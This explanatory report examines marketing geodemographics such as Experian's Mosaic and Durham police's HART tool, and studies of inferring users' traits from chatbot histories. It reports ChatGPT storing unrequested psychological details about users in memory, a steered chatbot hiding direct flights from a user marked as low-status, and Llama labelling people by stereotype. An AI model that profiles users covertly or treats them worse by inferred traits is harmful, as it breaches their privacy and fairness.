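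Webber gives two reasons why neighbourhoods matter. First, housing affects what people need, so a household in a tower block doesn't need a lawn mower, whatever its income. Second, people are influenced by those around them. A postman in Bexhill, a seaside town in southern England, is more likely to vote Conservative than one in a similar street in Wath upon Dearne, a Yorkshire mining town, because the people around them have different politics. Unpublished police research from Devon and Cornwall suggested that residents of some poor estates were worse insurance risks mainly because they lived near habitual criminals. Pricing insurance by neighbourhood may therefore reflect the risk correctly while charging residents for what their neighbours do.

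The Liverpool figures control for only one personal trait, class. People in the subdivided houses may also have been younger, in worse health or less qualified than people of the same class elsewhere, and the table can't separate these differences from the effect of the place. This doesn't matter much to a marketer, who needs only a prediction. But it does mean that neighbourhood data should add less to the prediction as a company learns more about each person, which Webber accepts. A phone company or a shop with a loyalty card might collect 500 to 1,000 useful facts about a customer in a year and has little need for neighbourhood data, while a pension provider might collect only one.

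Like the phone company, an assistant's provider has a lot of data on its frequent users, but like the pension provider, it has little on new ones. A bought segment would therefore help it most with people who have just signed up. But even a lot of data can be the wrong kind for a particular prediction. Webber doubts that the supermarket chain Tesco could predict from its customers' groceries which cars they want, and thinks geodemographic data would do better. Similarly, a user who discusses only spreadsheets with an assistant may reveal little about the rest of their life.

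Finer geographic detail does not always improve predictions, although Experian promotes its household-level inputs. Great Universal Stores, a British mail-order company, found that an old classification of wards improved its predictions of who would respond to a mailing more than a newer one based on postcodes did. Webber suspects that the larger areas captured social influences that the smaller ones missed. Burns (2018) notes that classifying individuals avoids the ecological fallacy but may similarly miss local effects on voting and newspaper readership.

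### How a mailing can pay when many labels are wrong

Webber's argument is about averages, and a mailing shows how useful a good average can be. Suppose a bank wants to promote a children's savings account in a town of 100,000 households, of which 20,000 have young children. It buys a segment of 10,000 households called Young Families. Of these, 6,000 have young children, so the label is wrong for 4,000 households, and the segment misses 14,000 households that have young children. Suppose 4% of households with young children open an account after getting a letter, and 0.5% of other households do, perhaps because they have grandchildren.

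Mailing the segment is profitable for the bank even though two in five of its households don't have young children. If the bank writes to 10,000 households at random, the 2,000 with young children open 80 accounts and the other 8,000 open 40, for a total of 120. If it writes to 10,000 households in the segment, the 6,000 with young children open 240 accounts and the other 4,000 open 20, for a total of 260. Either mailing costs £5,000, at 50p a letter. Each account is worth £30 to the bank, so the random mailing brings in £3,600, a loss of £1,400, and the segment mailing brings in £7,800, a profit of £2,800.

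The bank never needs to find out which labels were wrong, and a childless household that gets the letter can throw it away. But if the local council used the same label to decide which households to visit with an offer of free childcare, it would waste 4,000 visits and never reach 14,000 families with young children. The errors would matter more here, even though the label would be just as accurate and still three times as good as picking households at random.

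To attract advertisers, segments inferred from conversation logs need only be more accurate than the products already available at a similar price, some of which can't reliably distinguish men from women. The provider could use what users have already told it, without paying for the data, whereas a broker has to guess from browsing.

There is some evidence that a company's own data and the context of an advertisement work better than bought segments. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann and Tucker studied advertisers trying to reach people who make decisions about information technology at work. Audiences chosen using the company's own demographic data, or the context in which the advertisement appeared, did better than both bought segments and random selection. An assistant's provider has its own data about users and can also see what they are currently asking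 about. However, the study did not involve chat logs, and an advertiser that needs only the context has less reason to want a stored profile of the user.

### Mosaic in Durham's custody suites

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used Mosaic in the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which it developed with statisticians at the University of Cambridge. HART forecast whether people under arrest would commit a serious offence such as robbery over the next two years ("high" risk), a less serious one ("moderate") or none ("low"). Only people rated moderate were eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let those who completed it avoid prosecution. Someone wrongly rated high could therefore lose the chance to avoid a criminal record.

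*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes how HART worked. Two of the paper's four authors, Sheena Urwin and Geoffrey Barnes, had helped to develop or test it. HART's developers built it from about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012, using 34 predictors, most of them about the person's criminal history. The two address predictors were the first part of the postcode and the Mosaic code, which was grouped into the 28 codes most common in the county. HART consisted of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorted a person through a series of questions and then voted for high, moderate or low risk. Mosaic had no fixed weight because its effect on each vote depended on the other answers. The published accuracy figures are for the whole model, so they don't show whether Mosaic improved it.

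The campaign group Big Brother Watch revealed the force's use of Mosaic in April 2018. Its report *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018) stated that the force had paid Experian £25,913 for Mosaic, and quoted Experian's descriptions of the types. Experian wrote that members of a type called Asian Heritage who had jobs were "generally in low paid routine occupations", and it associated other types with first names such as Stacey, Liam and Abdi. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, called the profiles "crude and offensive" and objected to using them in decisions about people's freedom.

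A longer analysis, Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), raised two statistical problems that Oswald and colleagues had already acknowledged. The first is a feedback loop. If police concentrate on postcodes with high forecasts, they will arrest more people there, and those arrests will raise the forecasts when the force updates the model. The second is that the developers designed HART to err towards rating people as high risk, because they thought it worse to miss a future violent offender than to overestimate someone's risk.

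Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, replied that Durham had bought Mosaic to understand and engage with its communities, and that the code was one variable in the initial version of a research project. Urwin added that the final decision remained with the custody sergeant. In the early research, officers' own forecasts matched HART's in only 55.5% of cases. But they made those forecasts without seeing HART's, so the figure doesn't show how often a sergeant who saw a high-risk rating would overrule it.

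When Urwin tested HART on almost 15,000 custody records from 2013, its forecast was right for 62.8% of them. In the data used to build it, just under half of the cases were moderate, so a rule that always answered "moderate" would have been right nearly half the time. HART identified 52.7% of the people who went on to commit serious offences. A later study put its overall accuracy at 53.8%, which is not far above what the "moderate" rule would probably achieve. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, by the criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials, compared this accuracy to flipping a coin, but that comparison is wrong for a forecast with three possible answers.

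Supporters of such tools point out that human judgement is also poor. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that Barnes's research found HART slightly more accurate than Durham's custody officers. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) argues that an imperfect tool is often better than none, because unaided human decisions are biased and inconsistent and their errors are harder to measure. This is a good reason to test tools against the people they assist, but including a marketing segment among the inputs would need its own evidence.

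Durham removed Mosaic from HART less than three weeks after the 2018 report, as Big Brother Watch (2019) learned through a freedom of information request. The group credits its own campaign, which may well have mattered, but the force had already planned to remove one of the two address predictors. Experian also renamed the types. Asian Heritage became Large Family Living, and Disconnected Youth became Youthful Endeavours with the same description. Changes like these may achieve little. Kent and colleagues warn that a machine-learning model can reconstruct a removed sensitive trait from other variables, and the first half of a postcode could provide some of the same information as a Mosaic code.

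The force kept using HART until 2021, when it ended the project because of the resources needed to keep the model up to date and properly supervised. According to Fair Trials, the force had by then used it to assess 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times, and 3,292 of those assessments produced a high-risk rating.

Experian says it makes no decisions from its segments and leaves that to its clients. A provider that sold segments inferred from chats could say the same, and it might not know how a client would use them either. The effect on a person with the wrong label depends on what the client decides, and on whether the person can find out about the label and challenge it. Fair Trials says it is unclear whether anyone in Durham was told that a forecast had influenced a charge against them.

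## Tests of inference from text and from real ChatGPT histories

The data brokers that Neumann and colleagues tested had only records of people's browsing, whereas a conversation log contains people's own words. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can guess the writer's age, gender or income from those words without special training. Researchers test how often such guesses are right by collecting texts from people whose traits they know and comparing the guesses with those traits.

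Accuracy depends heavily on the texts. Guesses based on language models have been more than 90% accurate on conversations that other models invented. But on real people's conversations, a strong model did worse on several traits than always guessing the same answer would have.

### Reddit posts and invented conversations

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had language models infer traits such as age, income, occupation and location from the comments of several hundred Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, was right about 85% of the time and cost far less than a human investigator. However, the answers used for scoring came from people who had read the same profiles, so the test mostly covered traits that a careful reader could work out, and users who revealed little about themselves hardly affected the results.

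Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested whether a model's internal data contained information about the user. A model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple formulas that weight and add those numbers, to predict the user's age group, gender, education or socioeconomic status. On Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the best probes were 94% accurate for gender, 96% for education, 97% for socioeconomic status and 98% for age.

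The researchers had no chats from users with known traits, so they had two models write the conversations. They typically instructed the model to write a chat with a male user and make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender. The probes therefore learned to recognise how the models portrayed men or poor people, and real men and poor people may write quite differently.

Chen and colleagues also showed that such information can change the answers people get. They asked the chatbot about travel to Hawaii, and its answer included both direct and connecting flights. When they altered the chatbot's internal numbers to indicate a user of low socioeconomic status, its answer was that no direct flights were available.

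Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on real people's conversations with chatbots and got much lower scores. The best macro F1 (which counts each class equally) was around 0.4 when the probes had to distinguish every category of a trait. It was around 0.7 when the researchers reduced each trait to two equally common classes, for which guessing would give about 0.5.

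### What one real conversation gives away

Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked a model directly for users' traits. They used Kimi K2.6, a far stronger model than the ones they had probed, and the public PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people in 75 countries chatted with 21 models and reported their own traits. They gave Kimi one conversation at a time and asked it to pick a category for each of seven traits. It refused for 530 of the 8,011 conversations, mostly on controversial subjects. The table compares its score on the rest, effectively the percentage of conversations it labelled correctly, with the score for always giving the most common answer.

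| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple rule on two of the seven traits. It leaned heavily towards common answers such as "male" and "18–34", but on the other five traits it would have got more labels right by always giving the most common answer. For education, it did no better than picking one of the three levels at random.

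The test was hard in some ways. The researchers switched off Kimi's extended reasoning to save money, and one conversation is much less than a provider would have. The people who collected PRISM had also asked for controversial or value-laden topics in almost two thirds of the conversations, which may be better evidence of someone's politics than of their schooling or marriage.

In their conversations, younger people discussed job searches more, and older people discussed elections, climate change and the weather more. Women were more likely to bring up recipes, travel and holiday planning, and men to bring up sport, music and artificial intelligence. Differences like these can be real on average but far too small to sort individuals into groups, just as a question twice as common among high earners raises the estimated chance that someone is a high earner from 70% to only 82%.

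Conversation histories can also affect people without anyone inferring a trait. Neplenbroek and colleagues ended each conversation with a question about what salary to ask for. Across three other models, the largest significant gap in average recommendations between demographic groups was $571, but recommendations in two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic explained more than the person's traits did. The models suggested higher salaries after chats about luxury travel and lower ones after chats about job hunting. Younger people talk about job hunting more, which helps explain why the models gave them slightly lower figures.

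### 1,057 donated histories

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports the closest test to what a provider could do. The researchers obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, a platform for paid online tasks. The donors also answered a demographic survey, which provided the correct answers for checking the inferences.

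The researchers used Llama 3.3, a later and larger model from Meta, to classify 1.24 million messages from the donors and found personal information in 34.5% of them. About a quarter of these messages concerned work or education, 19% habits, 12% mood or personality, and 6% money. Only 1.5% stated an age and 0.3% a gender. The median user had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history. The classifier counted even a remark about blocking trackers in Firefox as personal information, so the 34.5% includes a good deal that most people wouldn't mind sharing.

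The researchers removed messages in which users identified themselves, such as one that begins "As a 25 year old woman", so that the test would measure inference rather than the reading of stated facts. They then had Llama 3.3 infer each donor's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. They had also used Llama 3.3 as the filter, so that the model making the guesses would not have access to self-descriptions that a weaker filter had missed.

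The next table gives the results for the whole history. The simple rule always predicts "India", "man" or "25–34", the most common answers in this group.

| Trait | Accuracy | Accuracy of the simple rule | Weighted F1 | Weighted F1 of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 76% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Llama beat the simple rule on all three traits, and it also beat a conventional machine-learning model trained on the donors' vocabulary, style, topics and sentiment. Its gender result looks far ahead of the rule on weighted F1, because the rule never correctly identifies a woman, but on accuracy Llama labelled only about ten more people in every hundred correctly.

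Country was by far the easiest trait to infer, but also the least useful to a provider, which can estimate a user's location from their IP address. Portuguese identifies most Brazilians, and a question about an Indian entrance exam probably comes from an Indian student. Without such clues, Llama often placed people in the wrong part of the world. It placed 124 donors outside the four countries, including 98 in the United States and 15 in the United Kingdom. It recognised 95% of the Indians but only 53% of the Pakistanis.

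Llama identified 89% of the men and 50% of the women. By the paper's counts, it labeled 237 donors as women and was right about 181 of them, or 76%, in a group that was 34% women. That is 2.2 times the rate expected by chance, a larger improvement than any of the brokers' labels achieved in the Australian panel test. Its label "man" was right 79% of the time, compared with 66% expected by chance.

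Llama identified none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over. It did best with those aged 18 to 24 (69%) and worse with each older bracket (51%, then 35%).

Llama reached most of its final accuracy after reading the first 5% of each history. It was right about the gender of 73% of donors at that point and 76% after the full history. Age accuracy rose from 43% to 52%, and country accuracy from 59% to 81%, although country accuracy for Brazilians fell from 94% at a quarter of the history to 81% at the end. A provider with years of logs might therefore not know much more about a user's gender than it did after a few weeks.

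The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported much higher weighted F1 scores than the November 2026 revision, which is the source of the figures above. The May scores were 0.90 for gender, 0.88 for country and 0.84 for age. They were probably higher because of how the guesses were scored. In the May version, Zaman and Garimella showed Llama the first 5% of a history, then the first 10%, and so on up to the whole. They stopped as soon as a guess matched the survey and scored that guess, so Llama had up to twenty attempts at each question. With twenty attempts, guessing a donor's gender by coin toss would score almost 100%. A provider that doesn't know the true answer couldn't use this method, because it couldn't tell when to stop.

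This makes a large difference for the over-45s. In the May version, Llama identified 36% of them, because it had guessed the right bracket at some stage for about 21 of the 59. When it read the whole history once, it identified none of them.

The two versions also describe the donors differently. In the May version, the 1,057 donors had no self-identifying messages in their histories. The abstract of the November version describes a filter that removes such messages and keeps the rest of each person's history. A provider has no reason to remove these messages, so with complete logs it would probably exceed all of these scores for users who state their traits.

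The donors are not typical users either. More than three quarters were under 35, and Zaman and Garimella note that Clickworker attracts people who are young, fluent in English and comfortable with technology. None live in Britain or the United States, where Experian sells the versions of Mosaic described above. The results show that a model can recover some traits from text, but the exact percentages apply only to this group.

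### Four stereotypes behind the errors

Zaman and Garimella also asked Llama to explain each guess in two or three sentences. One of them read a sample of 600 explanations and found four recurring assumptions. Keyword counts in the full set showed the same patterns.

The first was that people who ask about technical subjects are men. Programming, networking, cybersecurity and finance all pushed the guess towards "man", often with the phrase "male-dominated". The second was that people with technical skill are Westerners, so Llama placed Nigerian and Pakistani users in the United States or Britain. Llama also tended to guess that users were American if they wrote fluent English without local slang or a local currency. Finally, it associated modern software, career advice and short informal messages with youth, so it placed older people who asked about 3D animation, or for help with a job application,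 in a younger age bracket.

A model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of how it reached the answer, as the researchers acknowledge. Llama's errors are firmer evidence, and they are consistent with stereotyping. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men and only 56 of the 697 men for women. Some imbalance would arise even without stereotypes, because a method given the information that two thirds of the donors were men would do best to guess "man" when it had little evidence about a person. But nobody told Llama the make-up of the group, and a prior assumption that most users are men would not explain why technical topics come up in almost every explanation of a woman mislabelled as a man.

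Guessing from stereotypes harms people whether the guess is right or wrong. A young man who asks about Linux fits the stereotype and loses privacy because the guess is correct. A woman who asks the same questions keeps her gender private, but any system that relies on the label will treat her as a man. Zaman and Garimella point out that wrong guesses fall on identifiable groups, namely women in technical work, older people with up-to-date skills and professionals in poorer countries.

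The errors would also distort a company's conclusions about the groups. Suppose a provider labelled its users this way and then profiled its female users, much as Experian describes its segments. Many of the women who discuss programming would be missing because the model had labelled them as men, so the profile would wrongly suggest that women seldom discuss programming. The provider would be mistaking the model's assumption for a fact about its users. An outside survey could reveal the mistake, but analysing more logs the same way would only repeat it.

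Llama also undercounted women, labelling 22% of the donors as women when 34% were. A provider could correct for this by measuring the error rates on a sample of surveyed users. If Llama labels 50% of women and 8% of men as women, and it labels 30% of another group as women, then the true share of women in that group, s, satisfies 0.50 × s + 0.08 × (1 − s) = 0.30, which gives about 52%. The correction works only if the error rates are the same in the sample and the other group, and they would differ if, for instance, the other group had more female programmers.

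### Chat logs compared with search and video histories

Advertisers have long used people's search and viewing records, so it matters whether chat logs add anything. A group of 212 donors in India also gave Zaman and Garimella their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. Llama guessed these donors' traits from each type of record separately.

| Record | Weighted F1, age | Weighted F1, gender | Women identified (of 38) |
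|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT history | 0.54 | 0.88 | 20 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 23 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 22 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.86 | 18 |
| Always the commonest answer | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0 |

The gender scores are less impressive than they look because 174 of the 212 people are men. Always answering "man" is right for 82% of them and scores 0.74. Google searches identified three more of the 38 women than ChatGPT histories did, which could easily be chance. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, probably because people discuss their studies and careers with an assistant at length. None of the four records identified any of the 18 people aged 45 or over.

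Llama predicted religion well from YouTube searches, with a weighted F1 of 0.83, because many people search for prayers, rituals and scripture by name. For other users, it used clues such as Urdu or Hindi script and whether they watched Pakistani or Indian dramas. Religion is among the most sensitive traits in India, and people searching for a video probably don't think they are revealing theirs.

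Income was harder to infer. Llama associated searches for business software and premium services with high incomes, and searches for government exams and bargains with low ones. But well-paid people also look up films, directions and homework help, and Llama tended to put them in a middle band of 20,000 to 50,000 rupees a month. Students and people on low incomes also look up expensive products and professional qualifications, and Llama often overestimated their incomes. Searches reflect what people are curious about, which may be quite different from what they can afford. The same problem would arise with an assistant, since people can use it to plan luxury holidays they can't afford.

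A company that holds several of these records for one person could combine them, though the researchers did not test this. This is plausible, since Google offers both a search engine and an assistant. Combining records would help less if the inferences from each tend to be wrong about the same people. Inferences from all of them failed with older users, which suggests that some of the errors overlap.

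### Personality

Marketing profiles cover attitudes as well as age and income, and several researchers have tried to infer personality from chats. They usually measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 volunteers in the United States and Britain, who also took a standard personality test. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, to place each person in one of three classes for each trait.

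The models beat chance "in multiple cases", but not in all. The researchers' best example is extraversion, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline on chats about relationships and personal reflection. This gain is relative, so if the baseline were one in three, accuracy would be 48%. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, accuracy reached up to 61% and improved with longer histories. It is hard to tell how good 61% is without the baseline for the same trait and topic. If 55% of the volunteers had fallen into one class, always guessing that class would have come close.

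News reports disagree about which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). Both reports overstate the findings in their headlines or opening lines, since the models chose among only three classes and were often wrong.

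The provider also controls what the assistant says. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters (2024) had people talk to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and correlated its personality estimates with their questionnaire results. When the chatbot behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant, the average correlation was 0.117, so the estimates accounted for little more than 1% of the differences between people. When it had instructions to draw out relevant information, the correlation was 0.443, or about 20% of the differences. Users found this chatbot as natural and pleasant as one with instructions to converse more naturally, and they preferred both to the plain assistant. A provider may therefore learn little about personality from logs of ordinary requests, but it could have its assistant ask for more information, and users might not mind or notice.

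### From a remark to a recorded fact

Systems that personalise an assistant's answers usually write and store statements about the user, such as "user is a Java developer". Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, checked how well conversations support such statements. They had Llama 3.3 extract statements from the chats of 47 real users and 30 invented ones, then hired three people to mark the statements as accepted, rejected or uncertain. The proportion of problematic statements was 22 percentage points higher for the real users.

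A language model then sorted the reasons for doubt. Of the doubtful statements, 54% treated a single remark as evidence of a lasting trait, such as inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. Another 20% had no support in the visible text. In 16%, the system recorded details of the task as facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience that existed only in a made-up cover letter. This last mistake hardly arises with property registers or shop sales records, but it can arise with assistants because people often ask them to write in someone else's voice.

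The annotators also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect. This limits how precisely anyone can score the system and suggests that people, too, often find it hard to infer a user's traits from a chat.

ChatGPT's own records contain similar guesses. Abhisek Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, which people had obtained by requesting their data under European law. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) reports that 80 people donated their archives and that the entries came from 65 of them. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained psychological details. When one person asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the person liked Nirvana. The headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological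 Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) goes further than this evidence. The entries exist to tailor answers, and the study describes an earlier version of the feature, which OpenAI has since replaced.

The guess about Nirvana is quite likely to be right, and a mistake would have few consequences. But once a system stores guesses in the same form as facts, the two can't be told apart later. Household files have the same weakness, since some of Experian's household-level inputs are estimates.

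Checking statements before storing them helps a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on their annotators' judgements to flag weak statements, which Llama then revised. On a test of 250 statements, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. Much of the error in such profiles therefore depends on how careful the company chooses to be. A company that earns more by selling segments for more people has less reason to discard doubtful statements than one that uses profiles to improve its answers.

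### Whether stronger models would do better

Llama 3.3 was released in December 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of December 2026. No published study appears to have tested one of those newer models on a large set of real histories with known demographics, so the scores above are probably closer to the minimum that current models could achieve than to the maximum.

Accuracy might improve with better models. In the May version's comparison, which used 100 guesses per trait, Llama 3.3 was 9 to 14 percentage points more accurate than a Llama model about a ninth of its size. A stronger model might notice subtler clues, and it could follow an instruction to answer "unknown" when the evidence is weak. Zaman and Garimella's model fell back on a stereotype in such cases. A provider could also train a model on its own surveyed users, so that it learns how women who use the service actually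 write.

Other results suggest that the gains may be modest. Kimi K2.6, a much newer model, did no better than guessing the most common answer on five traits, although it had only one conversation to read. In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked several models to detect poorly supported statements about users. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotators 68% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 67% and Llama 3.3 66%. With more detailed instructions, GPT-5.4 caught 97% of the poorly supported statements but wrongly flagged so many others that its accuracy fell to 59%.

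No model can infer a trait that has left no evidence in the text. If a 50-year-old woman and a 30-year-old man use an assistant only to fix spreadsheets, and ask the same things in the same way, even the best possible method will give them the same label. The gender scores levelled off early, perhaps because Llama had used up the clues in the text or perhaps because it was bad at finding them. These tests can't show which, but running a stronger model on the same histories would help.

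### From separate traits to a segment

Placing a user in a segment requires getting several traits right at once. From the donated histories, Llama inferred gender correctly for 76% of donors and age for 52%. If the errors are independent, both labels are right for about 40% of donors (0.76 × 0.52). Always guessing "man aged 25–34" would be right for about 26%, assuming gender and age are unrelated.

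The errors may not be independent. A woman in her fifties could be mislabeled on both traits because she asks about software, and if errors overlap like this, more of the other donors would have both labels right. The bounds that Duncan and Davis described for area totals apply here too, so both labels are right for at least 28% of donors (76 + 52 − 100) and at most 52%.

The average doesn't show how widely results differ between groups. The next table estimates the share of people in each segment whom Llama would place there. Each estimate multiplies the share of that gender that Llama identified by the share of that age bracket that it identified, again assuming independence.

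| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 62% | 35% |
| 25–34 | 46% | 26% |
| 35–44 | 31% | 18% |
| 45 and over | 0% | 0% |

A segment of young men would include most of the people it should, but a segment of women aged 35 to 44 would miss more than four in five. A segment of women over 45 would contain none of the women it should, whether or not the errors are independent, because Llama correctly identified nobody over 45. The method also could not have found members of Pension Prosperity, one of Experian's British groups.

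Adding income lowers the figures further. The weighted F1 for income was 0.56 in the Indian subgroup. For gender and age, weighted F1 and accuracy were within about a percentage point of each other, so 56% is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy on income. All three traits would then be right for about 0.40 × 0.56, or 22% of users. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since the income score comes from a different and smaller group and the errors may overlap.

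Even three correctly inferred traits would not identify a user's Mosaic type. To find Experian's Greenfield Dreamers, for example, a model would have to work out whether users have children, whether they own their home, and how large and how new it is. No study has measured how well a model infers home ownership or the size and age of a home from chats. Some users reveal most of these traits directly, such as someone who asks an assistant to draft a complaint to the builder about cracks in a new four-bedroom house and then asks about school places. A chat log could be better than Experian's file for such users, but the model would have to guess for users who reveal less.

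A provider that has a user's date of birth mainly needs to infer income, household and housing, where the evidence from chats is thinnest. With an accurate age in place of Llama's guess, the estimated chance of getting gender, age and income all right would rise from 22% to about 43% (0.76 × 0.56). For the many users who have paid and given a billing address, buying the segment from Experian would probably be easier than inferring it.

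No published study appears to have tested whether a model can assign chat users to an existing commercial segmentation such as Mosaic or Acorn. A simple experiment could test this. Volunteers would donate their chat histories and postcodes, a researcher would look up each postcode's type, and a model would try to identify that type from the chats alone. The baseline would be the most common type in the volunteer's town, since a provider could often infer the town from an IP address. A match would show only that the model's answer agreed with the commercial label, which is itself an estimate. Volunteers would therefore also need to describe their own households, so that researchers could check which was right when the two differed.

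## What providers' own studies show about who uses assistants

Providers can study their users without recruiting volunteers because they already have the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, both publish totals from their logs that show what people use assistants for and, to some extent, who the users are. These totals are the closest equivalent to census tables for assistants, and like census tables they describe groups, so applying them to a single user risks the ecological fallacy.

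### How OpenAI classifies messages and users

About 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week by July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The study sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. It excluded deleted conversations, logged-out users, anyone who had given an age under 18, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages, so the most privacy-conscious users are probably missing.

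Nobody on the research team read the messages. A tool called Privacy Filter first removed names and other identifying details. A language model then sorted each message into categories, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. One category was whether a message was probably part of someone's work. The model's prompt included "rewrite this HR complaint" as a work example and "does ice reduce pimples?" as a non-work example. The researchers compared the model's labels with human judgements on a public set of conversations.

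By this measure, 27% of messages in June 2025 were for work, down from 47% a year earlier. Most of the drop came from existing users changing their habits, so a likelihood ratio for work questions measured in 2024 could soon have been out of date.

ChatGPT does not ask for users' gender, so the researchers guessed it from first names, much as BISG estimates race from surnames. They looked up the names of more than a million users in lists such as the American Social Security records of popular names. If a name was missing or ambiguous, or the lists disagreed, they excluded the user. Among the rest, about 80% of active users had typically masculine names in the first months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 48% by June 2025.

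These percentages are easy to misquote because they leave out users whose names couldn't be classified. Quartz, a business news site, reported that more than half of weekly users had typically female first names, without mentioning this exclusion. If a fifth of users had unclassified names, 52% of the remainder would be only 42% of all users. The problem is worse in some countries than in others, and OpenAI's later *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) omits from its country comparisons any country where at least half of active users' names can't be classified. By then, users with typically feminine names were a majority worldwide, with a particularly large lead in Brazil and Poland, while typically masculine names dominated in Pakistan and Bangladesh.

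Age data comes from what users enter when they register, and only some users give their age. Among those who gave an adult age, users who said they were 18 to 25 sent about 46% of messages. That group would include a 16-year-old who claimed to be 19.

The researchers needed outside data on education and occupation. A vendor compiled job and degree information from public sources for about 130,000 users and held it in a data clean room. This is a restricted environment where two parties can run agreed calculations on their combined records without seeing each other's data. Six of the paper's authors and the data partner had to approve each query, and the clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the sample had contained 99 anaesthesiologists, for example, the clean room would have merged them into a broader category such as medical professionals or withheld the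 result. The vendor deleted the data when the study ended.

*How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist's blog post about the paper, reports that 37% of messages from people without a bachelor's degree were for work, compared with 46% for those with one and 48% for those with postgraduate education. The gaps roughly halved once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. The figure for people in computer occupations was 57%. All of these percentages are above the main sample's average of about a third, which suggests that the linked users were not typical, since people whose jobs and degrees are publicly listed are more likely to be professionals.

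This part of the study is also relevant to segmentation because it shows that a provider can match accounts to outside records about their holders. The clean room's rules limited the output to group totals, but a provider that wanted a label for each user could, in principle, agree on different rules with its data supplier.

OpenAI now updates these statistics regularly under the name Signals, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 had risen in almost every country over the previous year, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia.

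Outsiders can download the totals but not the conversations. This is the main complaint in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a later paper with the same title as the 2025 study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 1,252 complete histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found subjects that OpenAI's categories hide. For example, people in Nigeria and Pakistan often asked religious questions, which OpenAI groups with questions about symptoms under "practical guidance". Broad categories like this protect users, since a table that doesn't list religion separately can't be used to guess a user's religion, but they also make the table less useful for understanding a country.

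### Anthropic's clusters and maps

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model briefly describes each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and uses these to group similar descriptions. Another model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any summary that still contains private information.

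Clio's procedure resembles CACI's, except that it clusters conversations instead of postcodes. Its segments therefore group requests rather than people, and one person can appear in dozens of them.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. The method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

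In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to a million Claude conversations from one week in August 2025 and located each by its internet address. They calculated a usage index by dividing a place's share of conversations by its share of the working-age population. A Mosaic index score uses the same calculation, multiplied by 100. Richer countries generally scored higher on the usage index. Singapore scored 4.57, the United States 3.62 and India 0.27.

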